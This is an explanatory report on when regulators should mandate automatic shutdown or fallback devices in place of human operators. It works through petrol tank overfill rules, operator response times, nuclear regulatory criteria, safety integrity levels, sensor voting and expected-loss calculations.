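# Mandating automatic fallback and shutdown in fast safety-critical systems

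## What a mandate for automatic protection requires

A mandate for automatic protection legally requires a system to have a device that starts a protective action by itself when it measures a dangerous condition. Regulators have considered such mandates for nuclear reactors, trains and offshore wells, and legislators now face a similar choice in the shutdown laws and bills they have drafted for AI systems. The main argument for a mandate is that some hazards develop faster than a person can notice, diagnose and stop them. But automatic devices sometimes fail or act when nothing is wrong, and they cost money.

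The *time available* to prevent an accident runs from the first detectable sign of a hazard to the point where nothing can prevent the harm any more. Process engineers call a closely related quantity *process safety time*. Suppose a pipeline delivers petrol to a storage tank at 200 cubic metres an hour. The main level gauge has stuck, the petrol has risen past the level at which the transfer should have stopped, and a second sensor now registers the excess. The tank has 50 cubic metres of space left, so it will be full in 15 minutes. If the supply valve takes a minute to close, the time available is 14 minutes, and a person or an automatic system has to start closing the valve before then.

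### Four rules for one tank

A regulator can set no rule and let the owner decide what protection a tank needs. Legislators often do this for small quantities. *The Control of Pollution (Oil Storage) (England) Regulations 2001* do not apply to containers that hold 200 litres or less. In the United States, the federal rule for new underground storage tanks (USTs), *Performance standards for new UST systems*, does not require overfill prevention equipment for tanks that receive no more than 25 gallons at a time.

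Another possibility is to require an alarm that alerts a person to close a valve by hand. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fact sheet *UST Spill and Overfill Prevention* (2024), the alarm gives the delivery person time to shut off the flow, so it has to be where that person can easily see or hear it.

The regulator can instead require an automatic valve. The common type for underground tanks is mechanical and simple. The Texas environmental regulator's *Petroleum Storage Tank Spill and Overfill Prevention and Control* (TCEQ, 2024) describes a float or flapper that rises with the liquid and, at a preset level, shuts off or reduces the flow. The English regulations require an automatic overfill prevention device on a fixed tank only where the person controlling the filling cannot reasonably watch the tank and its vent pipe. That condition roughly tests whether a person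 could detect an overflow.

Finally, the regulator can require a result and leave the means open. Under eCFR's *Spill and overfill control*, owners and operators of underground tanks "must ensure that releases due to spilling or overfilling do not occur". This gives the owner the most freedom, but on its own it gives an inspector little to check before a release. Perhaps for that reason, the same section also requires the owner to confirm beforehand that the tank has room for the delivery and to ensure that the transfer is constantly monitored.

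Real rules tend to combine a general goal with specific requirements. The US rule for large above-ground oil tanks, reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Spill prevention, control, and countermeasure plan requirements for onshore facilities*, requires owners to engineer each installation "to avoid discharges" and to provide at least one device from a list. The list includes an alarm at a constantly attended station, a cutoff that stops the pump at a set level, a direct line of communication between the person gauging the tank and the pumping station, and fast-reading gauges. Trainers at the California Unified Program (2025) pointed out to inspectors that a person must be present to watch these gauges. According to EPA's *Failures of Overfill Prevention at Substantial Harm Oil Facilities* (2024), an owner may substitute other measures for those on the list if a professional engineer certifies that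 they protect the environment equally well.

### From detection to action

To prevent the overflow, a person or a machine has to detect that the level is too high, diagnose the cause, decide what to do, and act. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguish four matching functions (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and propose that designers can automate each to a different extent. Asking whether a tank is automated is therefore too coarse, because a tank with an alarm automates detection but leaves diagnosis, decision and action to people.

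| Rule | Detect | Diagnose | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Owner's choice | Owner's choice | Owner's choice | Owner's choice |
| Alarm and manual valve | Device | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic valve | Device | Nobody, at the time | Designer, in advance | Device |
| Required result | Owner's choice | Owner's choice | Owner's choice | Owner's choice |

The rows for no rule and for a required result are identical because neither approach assigns any particular step to a machine. Under a required result, however, an overflow breaches the rule whatever equipment the owner chose.

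The float valve in the table closes at a preset level without diagnosing whether the cause is a stuck gauge, a miscalculated delivery or a wave on the surface of the petrol. The people who chose that level made the diagnosis and the decision months or years earlier, when they judged that a level so high nearly always means an overfill and that stopping the flow is nearly always right. The valve skips both steps when it operates, which accounts for much of its speed and many of its mistakes.

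People can be slow at each step, for different reasons. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive and written jointly by regulators, companies and trade unions, gives examples from tank filling. An operator may not notice one alarm among many, and two simultaneous faults make diagnosis harder. Someone who knows what to do may still have to find the right valve and put on protective equipment first. The guidance also warns that operators may delay the decision to shut down if it could bring them criticism later.

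The same sensor can serve either kind of rule. The Health and Safety Executive describes a tank with a high-level alarm and, above it, an independent "high-high" sensor. The upper sensor may sound an alarm for an operator, or it may close valves and stop pumps directly. Even when the shutdown is automatic, the guidance calls for an alarm so that a person checks whether the flow has stopped.

### Choices that are easy to confuse

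Public argument about these rules often runs three separate choices together.

One distinction is between automatic and manual actuation. *Automatic actuation* means that a device starts the protective action by itself when a set condition, the *trigger condition*, is met. For the tank, this might be a level of 95 percent. *Manual actuation* means that a person starts the action, on the spot or remotely. A motorised valve is still manual if an operator closes it by pressing a button in a control room. The button gives the depot a *shutdown capability*, often called a kill switch, which is the ability of a person to stop a system. A depot can have an excellent kill switch without having any automatic actuation.

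Whether a device is automatic is separate from whether the law requires it. The US rule for new underground tanks requires overfill equipment for all but the smallest deliveries, but leaves automatic shutoff optional. The owner may install either a device that shuts off the flow automatically when the tank is no more than 95 percent full, or one that alerts the person making the delivery, by an alarm or by restricting the flow, at no more than 90 percent. A further option sets the limits partly by time, such as an alarm one minute before overfilling. The earlier warning makes sense because a person needs time to react before the tank fills. An owner may also fit an automatic valve where no law requires one.

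A mandate may also cover only new equipment, or it may require a *retrofit*, which means fitting the device to equipment already built or in service. Retrofits are usually harder, and legislators make allowances for them. The English regulations came into force in March 2002 but gave most containers already in use until September 2005 to comply. Those close to water or a well had until September 2003.

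The device can shut the transfer down or switch to a *fallback*, a simpler or more limited way of operating that takes over when normal operation is no longer safe. The Health and Safety Executive counts both automatic closure of the supply line and automatic diversion of the flow to another tank as overfill prevention. A flow restrictor is also a fallback, because petrol keeps arriving but more slowly.

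The action should bring the tank to a *safe state*, a condition in which the system can remain without causing the harm in question. With the valve shut and the level below the brim, the tank can stand for weeks if the remaining space leaves room for the petrol to expand as it warms. A restrictor alone does not bring the tank to a safe state, because even a slow flow eventually fills it. Diversion does so only if the second tank has room for the rest of the delivery.

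### Errors and reliability

A *demand* is an occasion on which the protective action is needed, such as when the gauge sticks and the petrol keeps rising. The valve can go wrong in two ways. In a *missed demand*, it fails to close when needed and the petrol overflows. A *spurious trip* is an unneeded closure, as when a wave lifts the float and the valve stops the delivery to a tank with plenty of room. Raising the trigger level reduces spurious trips but leaves less time to correct anything, so designers usually have to trade one error against the other.

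Engineers measure missed demands by the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that a protective function does not work when needed. They sort functions into four bands of required reliability, called *safety integrity levels* (SILs). Each level covers one order of magnitude of risk reduction, as Iddir explains in an overview of the international standards.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Missed demands |
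|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

The safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole function, from sensor to valve. Suppose that the upper sensor fails on 1 percent of demands, the relay that passes on its signal on 0.1 percent, and the valve on 3 percent. Any of these failures lets the petrol through, so the function fails on roughly the sum, 4.1 percent of demands, which puts it in SIL 1. If filling goes wrong badly enough to need this protection once every ten years, the tank will overflow about once every 240 years.

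If the relay is replaced by an operator who fails to respond properly to one alarm in ten, the total rises to about 0.14, which is too high even for SIL 1, and a better sensor would hardly help. These numbers are illustrative, but published judgements follow the same pattern. The Health and Safety Executive uses fully automatic protection to SIL 1 as its benchmark for large petrol tanks, and considers a system that includes an operator unlikely to rate above that level. Sammarco (2007), in *Programmable Electronic and Hardwired Emergency Shutdown Systems*, calculated the reliability of two designs of emergency stop for mining machinery. Both could reach SIL 3 for random hardware failures, but neither could exceed SIL 1 when a person had to start the shutdown. The analysis used estimated rates of human error, so it does not show how often miners actually fail to press the button.

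Reliability also depends on testing. An overfill valve may sit idle for years, and a fault that develops in that time stays hidden until the valve is tested or needed. The probability of failure on demand is approximately λT/2, where λ is the rate at which hidden faults arise and T is the interval between tests. If a valve develops such faults at a rate of 2 percent a year and the owner tests it every three years, the interval that EPA gives for inspecting overfill equipment on underground tanks, the probability is 0.03. If the owner tests it only every ten years, the probability rises to 0.1, and the valve alone uses up the SIL 1 allowance for the whole protective function.

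An owner could keep both protections, the operator with an alarm and the automatic valve. If the two share no parts, both fail on only about 0.14 × 0.041 of demands, or 1 in 170. But if one sensor drives both the alarm and the valve, its failure disables both, and the rate rises to about 1 in 70. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause disables several supposedly separate devices at once. This is why the British guidance prefers an overfill system that is physically and electrically separate from the ordinary tank gauge.

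A regulator who specifies only a safety integrity level addresses missed demands but not spurious trips, which the level does not measure. A valve that was permanently shut would never miss a demand to close, but it would also keep petrol from ever reaching the tank. The Health and Safety Executive does not treat a spurious trip as a failure of the safety function if the system carried out its action successfully, although it does want site operators to record such trips.

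### The order of the decision

A regulator deciding about the tank has five questions to answer, and the order matters because each answer narrows the next.

1. **Can a person act in time?** This means comparing the time available with the time that a realistic operator needs to detect, diagnose, decide and act. If 14 minutes are too few, an alarm and a manual valve cannot be the only protection, however well the depot trains its staff.
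2. **Who errs less, and at what cost?** Where a person could act in time, the regulator still has to compare the missed demands and spurious trips of both arrangements, weighting each error by the harm it does. Where no person could, the alternative to the device is an unprotected tank.
3. **What should the device do?** It might close the valve, slow the flow or divert the petrol. Closing the valve too fast can send a damaging pressure surge back up the pipeline, so the quickest stop is not always the safest.
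4. **Is the gain worth the cost?** Only now is there a definite device to price, including tests, interrupted deliveries and retrofits. If automatic closure costs too much on old tanks, the regulator may have to return to the previous question and consider a cheaper action.
5. **How should the rule be written?** The regulator can name the valve, set a reliability level or require only that the tank not overflow, and has to settle which tanks the rule covers, how often owners must test, and who may approve an alternative.

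## Finding out whether a person can act in time

To find out whether a person can prevent an accident, engineers list every step between the first sign of trouble and the end of the protective action, estimate how long each step takes, and compare the total with the time before harm occurs. The time people take is hard to estimate, and regulators differ in what evidence they accept.

### The calculation

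Suppose cooling fails at a chemical plant and the pressure in a vessel starts to rise. The vessel will burst 300 seconds later unless a valve cuts off the feed first. A sensor takes 10 seconds to register the rise and sound an alarm. The operator takes 60 seconds to notice the alarm, 120 to work out what has gone wrong, and 60 to reach and operate the valve control. The valve then takes 45 seconds to close. An automatic device skips the three human steps and needs about a second to process the signal.

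| Step | Person acts | Device acts |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor registers the rise | 10 s | 10 s |
| Operator notices the alarm | 60 s | none |
| Operator diagnoses the fault | 120 s | none |
| Operator or device starts the closure | 60 s | 1 s |
| Valve closes | 45 s | 45 s |
| **Total** | **295 s** | **56 s** |
| Left over from 300 s | 5 s | 244 s |

The valve takes 45 seconds to close, so the operator or the device has 255 seconds from the first sign to start closing it. The operator takes 250 seconds and the device takes 11.

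Automation saves only the time people take to respond. If the valve took 290 seconds to close, the automatic path would need 301 seconds and the vessel would still burst. The plant would then need a faster valve, a sensor that detects the fault earlier, or a vessel that withstands more pressure. A regulator who requires automatic actuation without checking how long the valve takes to close may therefore not make the plant any safer.

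Engineers can also shorten the time a person takes to act without automating the action. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives an example in *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), a guide for staff who review plants' requests to rely on operators after a fire. Some procedures require operators to take certain protective steps as soon as they detect and locate a fire, without waiting to diagnose any damage. If the chemical plant's operator had to close the valve at every high-pressure alarm, the total time would fall from 295 to 175 seconds. The operator would then act much like an automatic device and would sometimes close the valve when nothing was wrong.

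Figures from different sources are comparable only if they measure the time between the same two events. In the NRC guide, the time available runs from the cue for an action to the harmful consequence. By that definition, the time available at the chemical plant is 290 seconds, from the alarm until the vessel bursts. A rule that sets a minimum time has to specify which events start and end the period.

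### Slow responses

The operator in the example has 5 seconds to spare, but only if every estimate is right. Suppose operators take 60 seconds on average to notice the alarm, but eight in ten take 45 seconds and the other two take 120. The calculation still shows 5 seconds to spare, but the two slow operators would finish after 355 seconds, so the vessel would burst on one demand in five. That is twice the highest failure rate allowed for SIL 1. An average can hide these failures, so the useful figure is the share of operators who finish in time.

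Response times vary widely in experiments. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews studies of how people detect failures in automated systems, mostly in aircraft simulators. In one of these studies, Beringer and Harris (1997) tested 24 pilots on several malfunctions. When a fault rolled the aircraft rapidly, the pilots responded in 1.09 to 4.88 seconds. When the instrument that shows the aircraft's attitude drifted slowly, they took 12.7 to 263 seconds. A hazard that develops slowly may give people more time to act, but they may still respond too late because they take so long to notice it.

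Average response times also leave out cases in which the person never responds. In a 1968 experiment by Vreuls and colleagues, pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft, but only 5 of 216 in which it steered the aircraft slowly off course. Without a warning light, they took an average of 15.68 seconds to detect the first kind of failure, not counting the failures they missed. A warning light reduced misses, which suggests that a regulator should consider better alarms before concluding that people are too slow.

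People may also be slower when a failure surprises them. Parasuraman and colleagues (1996) found that people detected 70 percent of engine malfunctions when they did the monitoring task by hand, but less than 40 percent when automation did it and they supervised. The more reliable the automation was, the fewer of its failures they noticed. But in a simulator study by Ephrath and Curry (1977), 15 professional pilots missed failures only when they were flying the affected axis by hand. Gawron suggests that task complexity explains the conflicting results, since automatic control helped detection in aircraft landings and hindered it in simple tracking tasks.

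Alarms can also compete for an operator's attention. Kerstholt and Passenier (2000) asked 39 maritime students to diagnose faults on a simulated ship. False alarms slowed their solving of the real problems, partly because the students took problems one at a time. At the chemical plant, a single earlier fault in the queue could add 120 seconds of diagnosis, many times the spare time. An alarm flood, in which dozens of alarms arrive together, is a more extreme case. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* treats floods and nuisance alarms as influences on the operator's probability of failure on demand.

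Most of these experiments date from the 1960s to the 1990s, many had few participants, and people in a simulator usually expect something to go wrong. The experiments show how widely response times vary, but the measured times cannot be applied directly to a plant. The same caution applies to response times for drivers who must take over from an automated car, and to the pilot reactions that Boeing assumed for the 737 MAX.

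### Nuclear operators

Nuclear engineers have dealt with this variation by setting minimum times. A designer may *credit* an operator's action, meaning count it as protection in the safety analysis, only if the operator would have at least the minimum time to act. The approach goes back to the American Nuclear Society's *Criteria for safety-related operator actions*, which covered only actions that a plant's design depends on. Designers could treat other actions as helpful extras if the consequences were acceptable without them.

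The next standard, ANSI/ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), set time criteria for deciding whether an operator may perform an action or whether the plant needs an automatic protection system or a redesign. The 1994 edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, also set times that a design must allow before it can count on an operator to act.

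These minimums are cautious design allowances. The NRC notes that the 1994 standard assumes operators will normally act faster than its criteria require. This margin makes a late response less likely, but a regulator cannot tell from it how many crews would still be late.

NRC's *Crediting of Operator Actions in Place of Automatic Actions* (1997), a notice to reactor owners, described the standard's times as estimates of reasonable responses. Owners could use other times if they based them on analyses that took human performance into account. Even when an operator could act in time, the standard allowed reliance on that person only if a single mistaken manipulation would not push the plant past its design requirements. NRC reviewers also typically looked at the route the operator would take, the conditions there, the instruments, the training and the time needed to recover from a mistake.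 The notice imposed no requirements, but under existing rules an owner often needed NRC approval before replacing an automatic action with a manual one.

Two cases in the NRC notice show how such calculations fail. At the Salem plant, operators had to complete more than ten manual actions after a pipe break to keep cooling water flowing to the reactor. In 1996 the owner changed the procedure, assuming operators would have 11.3 minutes after a small break. The NRC found too little evidence for the hardest case, in which a valve fails to close automatically. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, the crew trials left out the extra steps it would require, and the analysis did not account for credible operator mistakes.

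An estimate of how long operators have to act is unreliable if it depends on something the accident itself may destroy. At the Prairie Island nuclear plant, tests in 1995 showed that an emergency water intake could not deliver enough water after an earthquake, so the owner planned for operators to shut off non-essential users of cooling water. The owner assumed they would have time to do this because a canal would remain usable for at least an hour, although the canal was not designed to withstand earthquakes. The NRC took enforcement action.

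The NRC guide of 2007 distinguishes *feasible* actions from *reliable* ones. An action that a crew completes in time on one attempt out of three is feasible but not necessarily reliable. It is reliable only if different crews succeed repeatedly under varying conditions. The agency therefore looks for extra time to cover problems that a drill may leave out, such as locked doors, a stiff handwheel, smoke and awkward breathing apparatus, and to let operators recover from a first mistake. The NRC convened expert panels in 2004 to estimate this margin, so this part of the method rests on professional judgement.

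The NRC expects more evidence when operators have less time to act. A simple task with several hours available may need only a short justification. When the task is complicated and operators have tens of minutes at most, the agency expects much more rigorous analysis, and it concedes that its pass-or-fail criteria may not settle whether they can act in time. In the chemical plant example, where the operator has less than five minutes, the owner would have to make an unusually strong case.

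The NRC also considered a general time criterion that would have forced some plants to automate. Its *Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* traces the proposal from 1978. Staff assumed that trained operators fail on about 1 in 100 demands under high stress and 1 in 1,000 in calmer conditions, compared with 1 in 10,000 for automatic controls. They acknowledged very large uncertainties in the result. In 2000 the agency closed the issue without new requirements, citing better operator training, simulators that matched individual plants, emergency procedures based on symptoms, and risk studies at every operating plant.

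The current edition of the standard, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to calculate, validate and track the times that manual actions need. Tracking matters because new equipment or a revised procedure can slow a crew down years after the original trial. For the same reason, NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016) provides for a review when a potentially significant modification changes what operators do, for instance by replacing automatic actions with manual ones.

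### Alarms in process plants

Chemical plants and refineries treat the operator as part of an alarm system. *Getting the most from your safety alarms* (Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands, 2016) cites the International Society of Automation's (ISA) definition, under which an alarm indicates an abnormal condition that requires a timely response. A signal that arrives too late for anyone to act on is therefore a poor alarm. Engineers also estimate how much a safety alarm reduces risk. ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682 both cover alarm management.

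Inspectors at Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) use a limit based on reliability. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm that reduces the risk of a major accident by a factor of up to 10 counts as a low-integrity function. If the owner claims a larger reduction, the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the equipment the operator controls together count as a safety instrumented system, and the stricter standard IEC 61511 applies. That standard permits an operator within the system, but the owner has to justify the reliability of the whole chain, and HSE does not specify what reliability to assign to the operator.

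EEMUA 191, an industry guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, covers alarm system design. According to a forum post at Instrumentation Tools, *Alarm system management procedures*, the guide recommends designing safety-related alarm systems to SIL 1 or 2 and keeping them independent of the ordinary process controls. A forum post is weak evidence for the guide's exact wording.

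Companies set minimum operator response times in their own procedures. *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, a consultancy page from The Petro Solutions, gives 10 to 15 minutes as a typical minimum when an operator can respond from the control room. This figure is a convention that companies can change, and it is weak evidence of how fast a particular operator is. It would still rule out manual protection for the vessel that bursts after 300 seconds. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a more careful method, which separately identifies the time required for a successful response, the time to decide and the time to act for each alarm.

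Even with plenty of time to act, an operator limits how reliable the whole function can be. For the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), Sammarco analysed two emergency stop designs for mining machinery, one with traditional hardwired circuits and one with a programmable controller. The calculation covered system layout, hardware failures, test intervals, fault detection and human error. The SIL 3 result for the hardware does not account for design mistakes. The programmable version was much simpler to design and validate, but neither version could compensate for the errors of a person who had to start the shutdown.

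The study's abstract is inconsistent about how low that limit is. The manually started system is below SIL 1 in one sentence but can reach SIL 1, and no higher, in another. The first of these sentences also gives a probability of failure on demand below 0.1, which would normally satisfy SIL 1, so the "less than" sign may be a misprint. Either way, better circuits would not bring a manually started system close to SIL 3. Sammarco concluded that such a system needs additional independent protection to exceed SIL 1.

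### Who has to prove it

Estimates of human response are often too uncertain to show whether an operator can act in time, so it matters who has the burden of proof. In 1981, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff proposed requirements for reactors that fail to shut down quickly during a foreseeable disturbance. The systems that limit the consequences would have to start automatically "unless it can be demonstrated" that an operator would have adequate information and could reasonably be expected to take the right action in time.

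The wording survives in Ohio Citizens for Responsible Energy's *OCRE Brief on the History and Intent of the ATWS Rule* (1984). The group was arguing in a licensing case that the Perry nuclear plant should automate one of these systems, so its interpretation is partisan, but the brief quotes the proposal directly. It also quotes a similar 1978 proposal, in which NRC staff reasoned that operators could not be relied on to respond quickly and correctly to the many signals and alarms of an abnormal event.

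The 1981 test requires that an operator have both the information and the time needed to act. An operator with an hour to act fails the test if a stuck gauge withholds that information, and so does one with perfect instruments but only 20 seconds. The plant's owner has to show that both conditions hold, because automatic actuation is the default and the owner is asking for an exception.

The chemical plant's owner might present the estimate of 295 seconds while the regulator suspected that some operators would take longer. If neither side had good data, the owner would fail the 1981 test and have to automate, but operators would stay in charge if the law instead required the regulator to prove that they were too slow. The burden of proof therefore matters most for rare accidents, where good data are hardest to get.

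To show with 95 percent confidence that crews fail on fewer than 1 demand in 10, an owner would need 29 trials without a failure. To show that they fail on fewer than 1 in 100, it would need 299. Both figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble a real emergency, which is hard to arrange when the crew knows it is in a drill. The phrase "reasonably be expected" does not require so many trials, but it also gives an inspector no pass mark.

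The 1981 test does not account for mistakes the device itself might make. NRC staff had considered that problem a year earlier, allowing for a two-minute delay before automatic actuation of a system in one type of reactor to reduce expensive false starts. (The rule the agency adopted in 1984 required automatic actuation of that system only at some plants.) At the chemical plant, a two-minute delay would still let the device close the valve about 124 seconds before the vessel burst. The operator would have a chance to cancel a false alarm, and the device would still protect the vessel if nobody noticed a real one.

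## Comparing the errors of people and automatic devices

An operator with enough time to prevent an accident may still fail to act. An automatic device may fail to act less often but shut the plant down more often when nothing is wrong. To choose between them, a regulator has to know how often each makes these two errors and how much harm each error does.

### The expected-loss criterion

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a simple criterion for choosing between a person and automation, based on the average outcome of relying on each. The calculation requires the probability of a failure, each option's rates of missed failures and false alarms, and the losses from wrong decisions and benefits of right ones.

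Suppose a chemical plant processes one batch at a time, and the pressure rises dangerously in a fraction p of batches. The operator or device protecting the vessel misses a fraction m of these demands, and each miss causes an accident that costs A. The same operator or device also stops a fraction f of the normal batches needlessly, at a cost of S each. The expected loss per batch is

p·m·A + (1 − p)·f·S

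Let m₁ and f₁ be the operator's error rates and m₂ and f₂ the device's. The device has the lower expected loss when

p·(m₁ − m₂)·A > (1 − p)·(f₂ − f₁)·S

The left side is the saving from fewer missed demands, and the right side is the cost of extra spurious trips. Even a necessary shutdown costs something, so strictly speaking, A is the cost of an accident minus the cost of the shutdown that would have prevented it.

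In an invented example, one batch in 10,000 becomes dangerous, an accident costs $100 million and a spurious trip costs $1 million.

| | Operator | Device |
|---|---|---|
| Share of demands missed | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Share of normal batches stopped | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Expected loss from missed demands | $3,000 | $100 |
| Expected loss from spurious trips | $100 | $1,000 |
| **Expected loss per batch** | **$3,100** | **$1,100** |

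The device reduces the cost of missed demands by $2,900 per batch but adds $900 in spurious trips, for a net saving of $2,000. If an accident costs only $20 million, the reduction shrinks to $580 while the extra trips still cost $900, so the operator is $320 cheaper. The device and the operator cost the same when an accident costs about $31 million.

If the operator has too little time to act, a vessel without the device is unprotected, so every demand is missed and there are no trips. At $20 million per accident, its expected loss is $2,000 per batch, compared with $1,020 with the device. A device that is worse than a capable operator can therefore still be much better than no protection.

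The result also depends on whose losses the calculation includes. An owner with $20 million in assets cannot lose more than that, even if an accident does $100 million of damage. The operator is therefore the better choice for the owner, even though the device is better for the public. This is one reason to require the device by law. Spurious trips also cause wider losses, such as the electricity a reactor fails to generate or the work interrupted when a monitor wrongly halts an AI agent.

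### Setting the trigger

The device's designer partly chooses its error rates, which the example treats as fixed. A higher trigger pressure causes fewer spurious trips and more missed demands. Designers typically set alarm thresholds low because they assume that misses do more harm than false alarms, according to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* (2007). They do not always realise that frequent false alarms create a cry-wolf effect, in which people stop taking the alarm seriously.

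*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) gives a formula for the trade-off between false alarms and misses. If the random noise in a measurement follows a bell curve, the chance of a miss is Φ(a − b√I), where a depends on how many false alarms the designer allows, b is the size of the signal, I is the precision of the evidence, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Allowing fewer false alarms raises a and therefore the miss rate, while more precise evidence lowers it.

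The quantity b√I measures how well a detector separates dangerous batches from normal ones. In the example, it is about 5.4 for the device and 4.2 for the operator. If the designer raises the trigger until the device trips spuriously as often as the operator does, once in 10,000 normal batches, the device will miss about 4.5 percent of demands. At $20 million per accident, its expected loss falls from $1,020 to about $190 per batch, well below the operator's $700. At $100 million per accident, it falls from $1,100 to about $550.

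So the operator did better at $20 million only because the designer had set the trigger badly. A regulator should compare each option at its best available setting before rejecting either. But real measurements often depart from a bell curve at the extremes, so the designer would have to check the new error rates in service.

A low threshold is clearly right for actions that do little harm when they are unnecessary. In 1995 the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, applied maximum thrust after a warning of high ground but left the speed brakes extended. Inagaki (2003) argues in *Adaptive Automation* that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash. A pilot would hardly ever want maximum thrust and speed brakes together, so a device that retracted the brakes in that situation would make few harmful mistakes.

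The harm an alarm causes can also change within seconds. Inagaki describes aircraft in which the fire bell stays silent during part of the takeoff, even if the sensors have correctly detected an engine fire. The bell may not ring until the aircraft has climbed to 400 feet, for example, or until 25 seconds after it passes the speed at which the pilots must decide whether to take off.

### Several sensors

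A designer can reduce errors further by fitting several sensors and requiring a certain number of them to register the hazard before the device acts. Engineers call each sensor with its wiring a *channel* and the counting rule *voting*. Suppose each channel misses 1 percent of demands and trips spuriously in 1 percent of normal batches, independently of the others.

If either of two channels can start the shutdown, the device misses a demand only when both channels miss it, which happens on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of demands. But either channel can also cause a spurious trip, so the rate of spurious trips nearly doubles, to 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. If both channels must agree, the device misses 0.0199 of demands and the rate of spurious trips falls to 0.0001.

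A device that follows the majority of its three channels errs only when at least two of them err together. The chance of this is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. The same calculation applies to missed demands and spurious trips, so both fall by a factor of more than 30.

These results depend on the channels failing independently. Suppose instead that 5 percent of each channel's errors have a cause that affects every channel, such as a technician calibrating all the sensors with the same faulty instrument. Engineers call this share the *beta factor*.

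| Arrangement | Missed demands, independent channels | Spurious trips, independent channels | Missed demands, 5% common cause | Spurious trips, 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 1.99% | 0.059% | 1.94% |
| Both of two | 1.99% | 0.01% | 1.94% | 0.059% |
| Two of three | 0.030% | 0.030% | 0.077% | 0.077% |

The common cause makes all three channels miss 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 of demands, and independent errors add only about 0.00027. The shared 5 percent accounts for about two-thirds of the missed demands under two-of-three voting, and misses are about 2.6 times as frequent as with fully independent channels. Ten identical channels would still miss at least 0.0005 of demands. Past this point, the designer would gain more from a different type of sensor or a second technician than from another identical channel.

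Sheridan and Nadler (2006) report in *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* that people sometimes treat closely related events as independent and so give one explanation too much weight. An operator may put too much trust in three gauges that agree if all three could be wrong for the same reason.

If sensors caused all of the device's errors in the chemical plant, two-of-three voting would cut its expected loss from $1,100 to about $60 per batch, even with the 5 percent common cause. But sensors rarely cause all of the errors. If the three channels control a single valve that sticks on 1 percent of demands, the device will still miss more than 1 percent of them.

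### Rare and catastrophic events

The hardest number to estimate is usually p, the chance that the hazard arises. At $100 million per accident and the original trigger setting, the device is a better choice than the operator only if more than about one batch in 32,000 becomes dangerous. To show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is lower than that, the plant would have to process about 97,000 batches without a dangerous rise in pressure.

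Expert judgement may not provide a reliable estimate of p. According to Sheridan and Nadler, people estimate proportions fairly well unless the proportions are close to 0 or 1, and tend to regard 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 million as much the same. A regulator can make the task somewhat easier by asking whether p is above or below the break-even value, since a rough answer is enough if p is clearly on one side.

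The operator's error rate is also uncertain, and it changes during a shift. Inagaki points out that people who outperform a machine at some task may stop doing so when they are tired or short of time. At $100 million per accident, the operator does as well as the device if they miss 10 percent of demands. A rested operator might achieve that rate, but a tired one might not. Inagaki also cites Sheridan's objection that such comparisons need data from the particular setting, most of which do not exist.

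Even with good data, a regulator may not want to minimise the average loss. Doing so treats a sure loss of $1 million as equal to a 1 percent chance of losing $100 million, although a town might survive losing $1 million but not $100 million. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss decision criteria other than expected value.

A regulator could, for example, cap the frequency of accidents at one in 100,000 batches. The operator would exceed this cap, with three accidents per 100,000 batches, while the device would meet it, with 0.1. The regulator would then choose the device even if each accident cost $20 million. This approach still requires an estimate of p, but the regulator doesn't have to put a price on a catastrophe. However, it sets no limit on what the owner must spend on spurious trips.

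### Combining the operator and the device

A plant can keep both protections, so that either the operator or the device can start the shutdown. If their errors are independent, both miss only 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003 of demands. A shared sensor would raise that figure, as it did for the petrol tank.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives an upper limit of √(d₁² + d₂²) on the combined performance of the operator and the device, where d₁ and d₂ measure how well each distinguishes danger from normal conditions. With the example's values of 4.2 and 5.4, the limit is about 6.9, enough to miss fewer than one demand in 10,000 at the device's original rate of spurious trips. To reach it, the operator would have to weigh both sources of evidence perfectly.

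The operator might instead be allowed to cancel a trip. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes a case in which such a check is pointless. An alert tells a control-room operator that a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. Going to look costs 750 shekels if the container is empty, and cleaning a container that still holds milk costs 5,040. When the operator also believes that the container is empty, the probability that it is empty is 0.99997, so cleaning it without looking costs well under one shekel on average. The operator should start cleaning even when suspecting a false alert, so the paper's measure of the operator's responsibility is zero.

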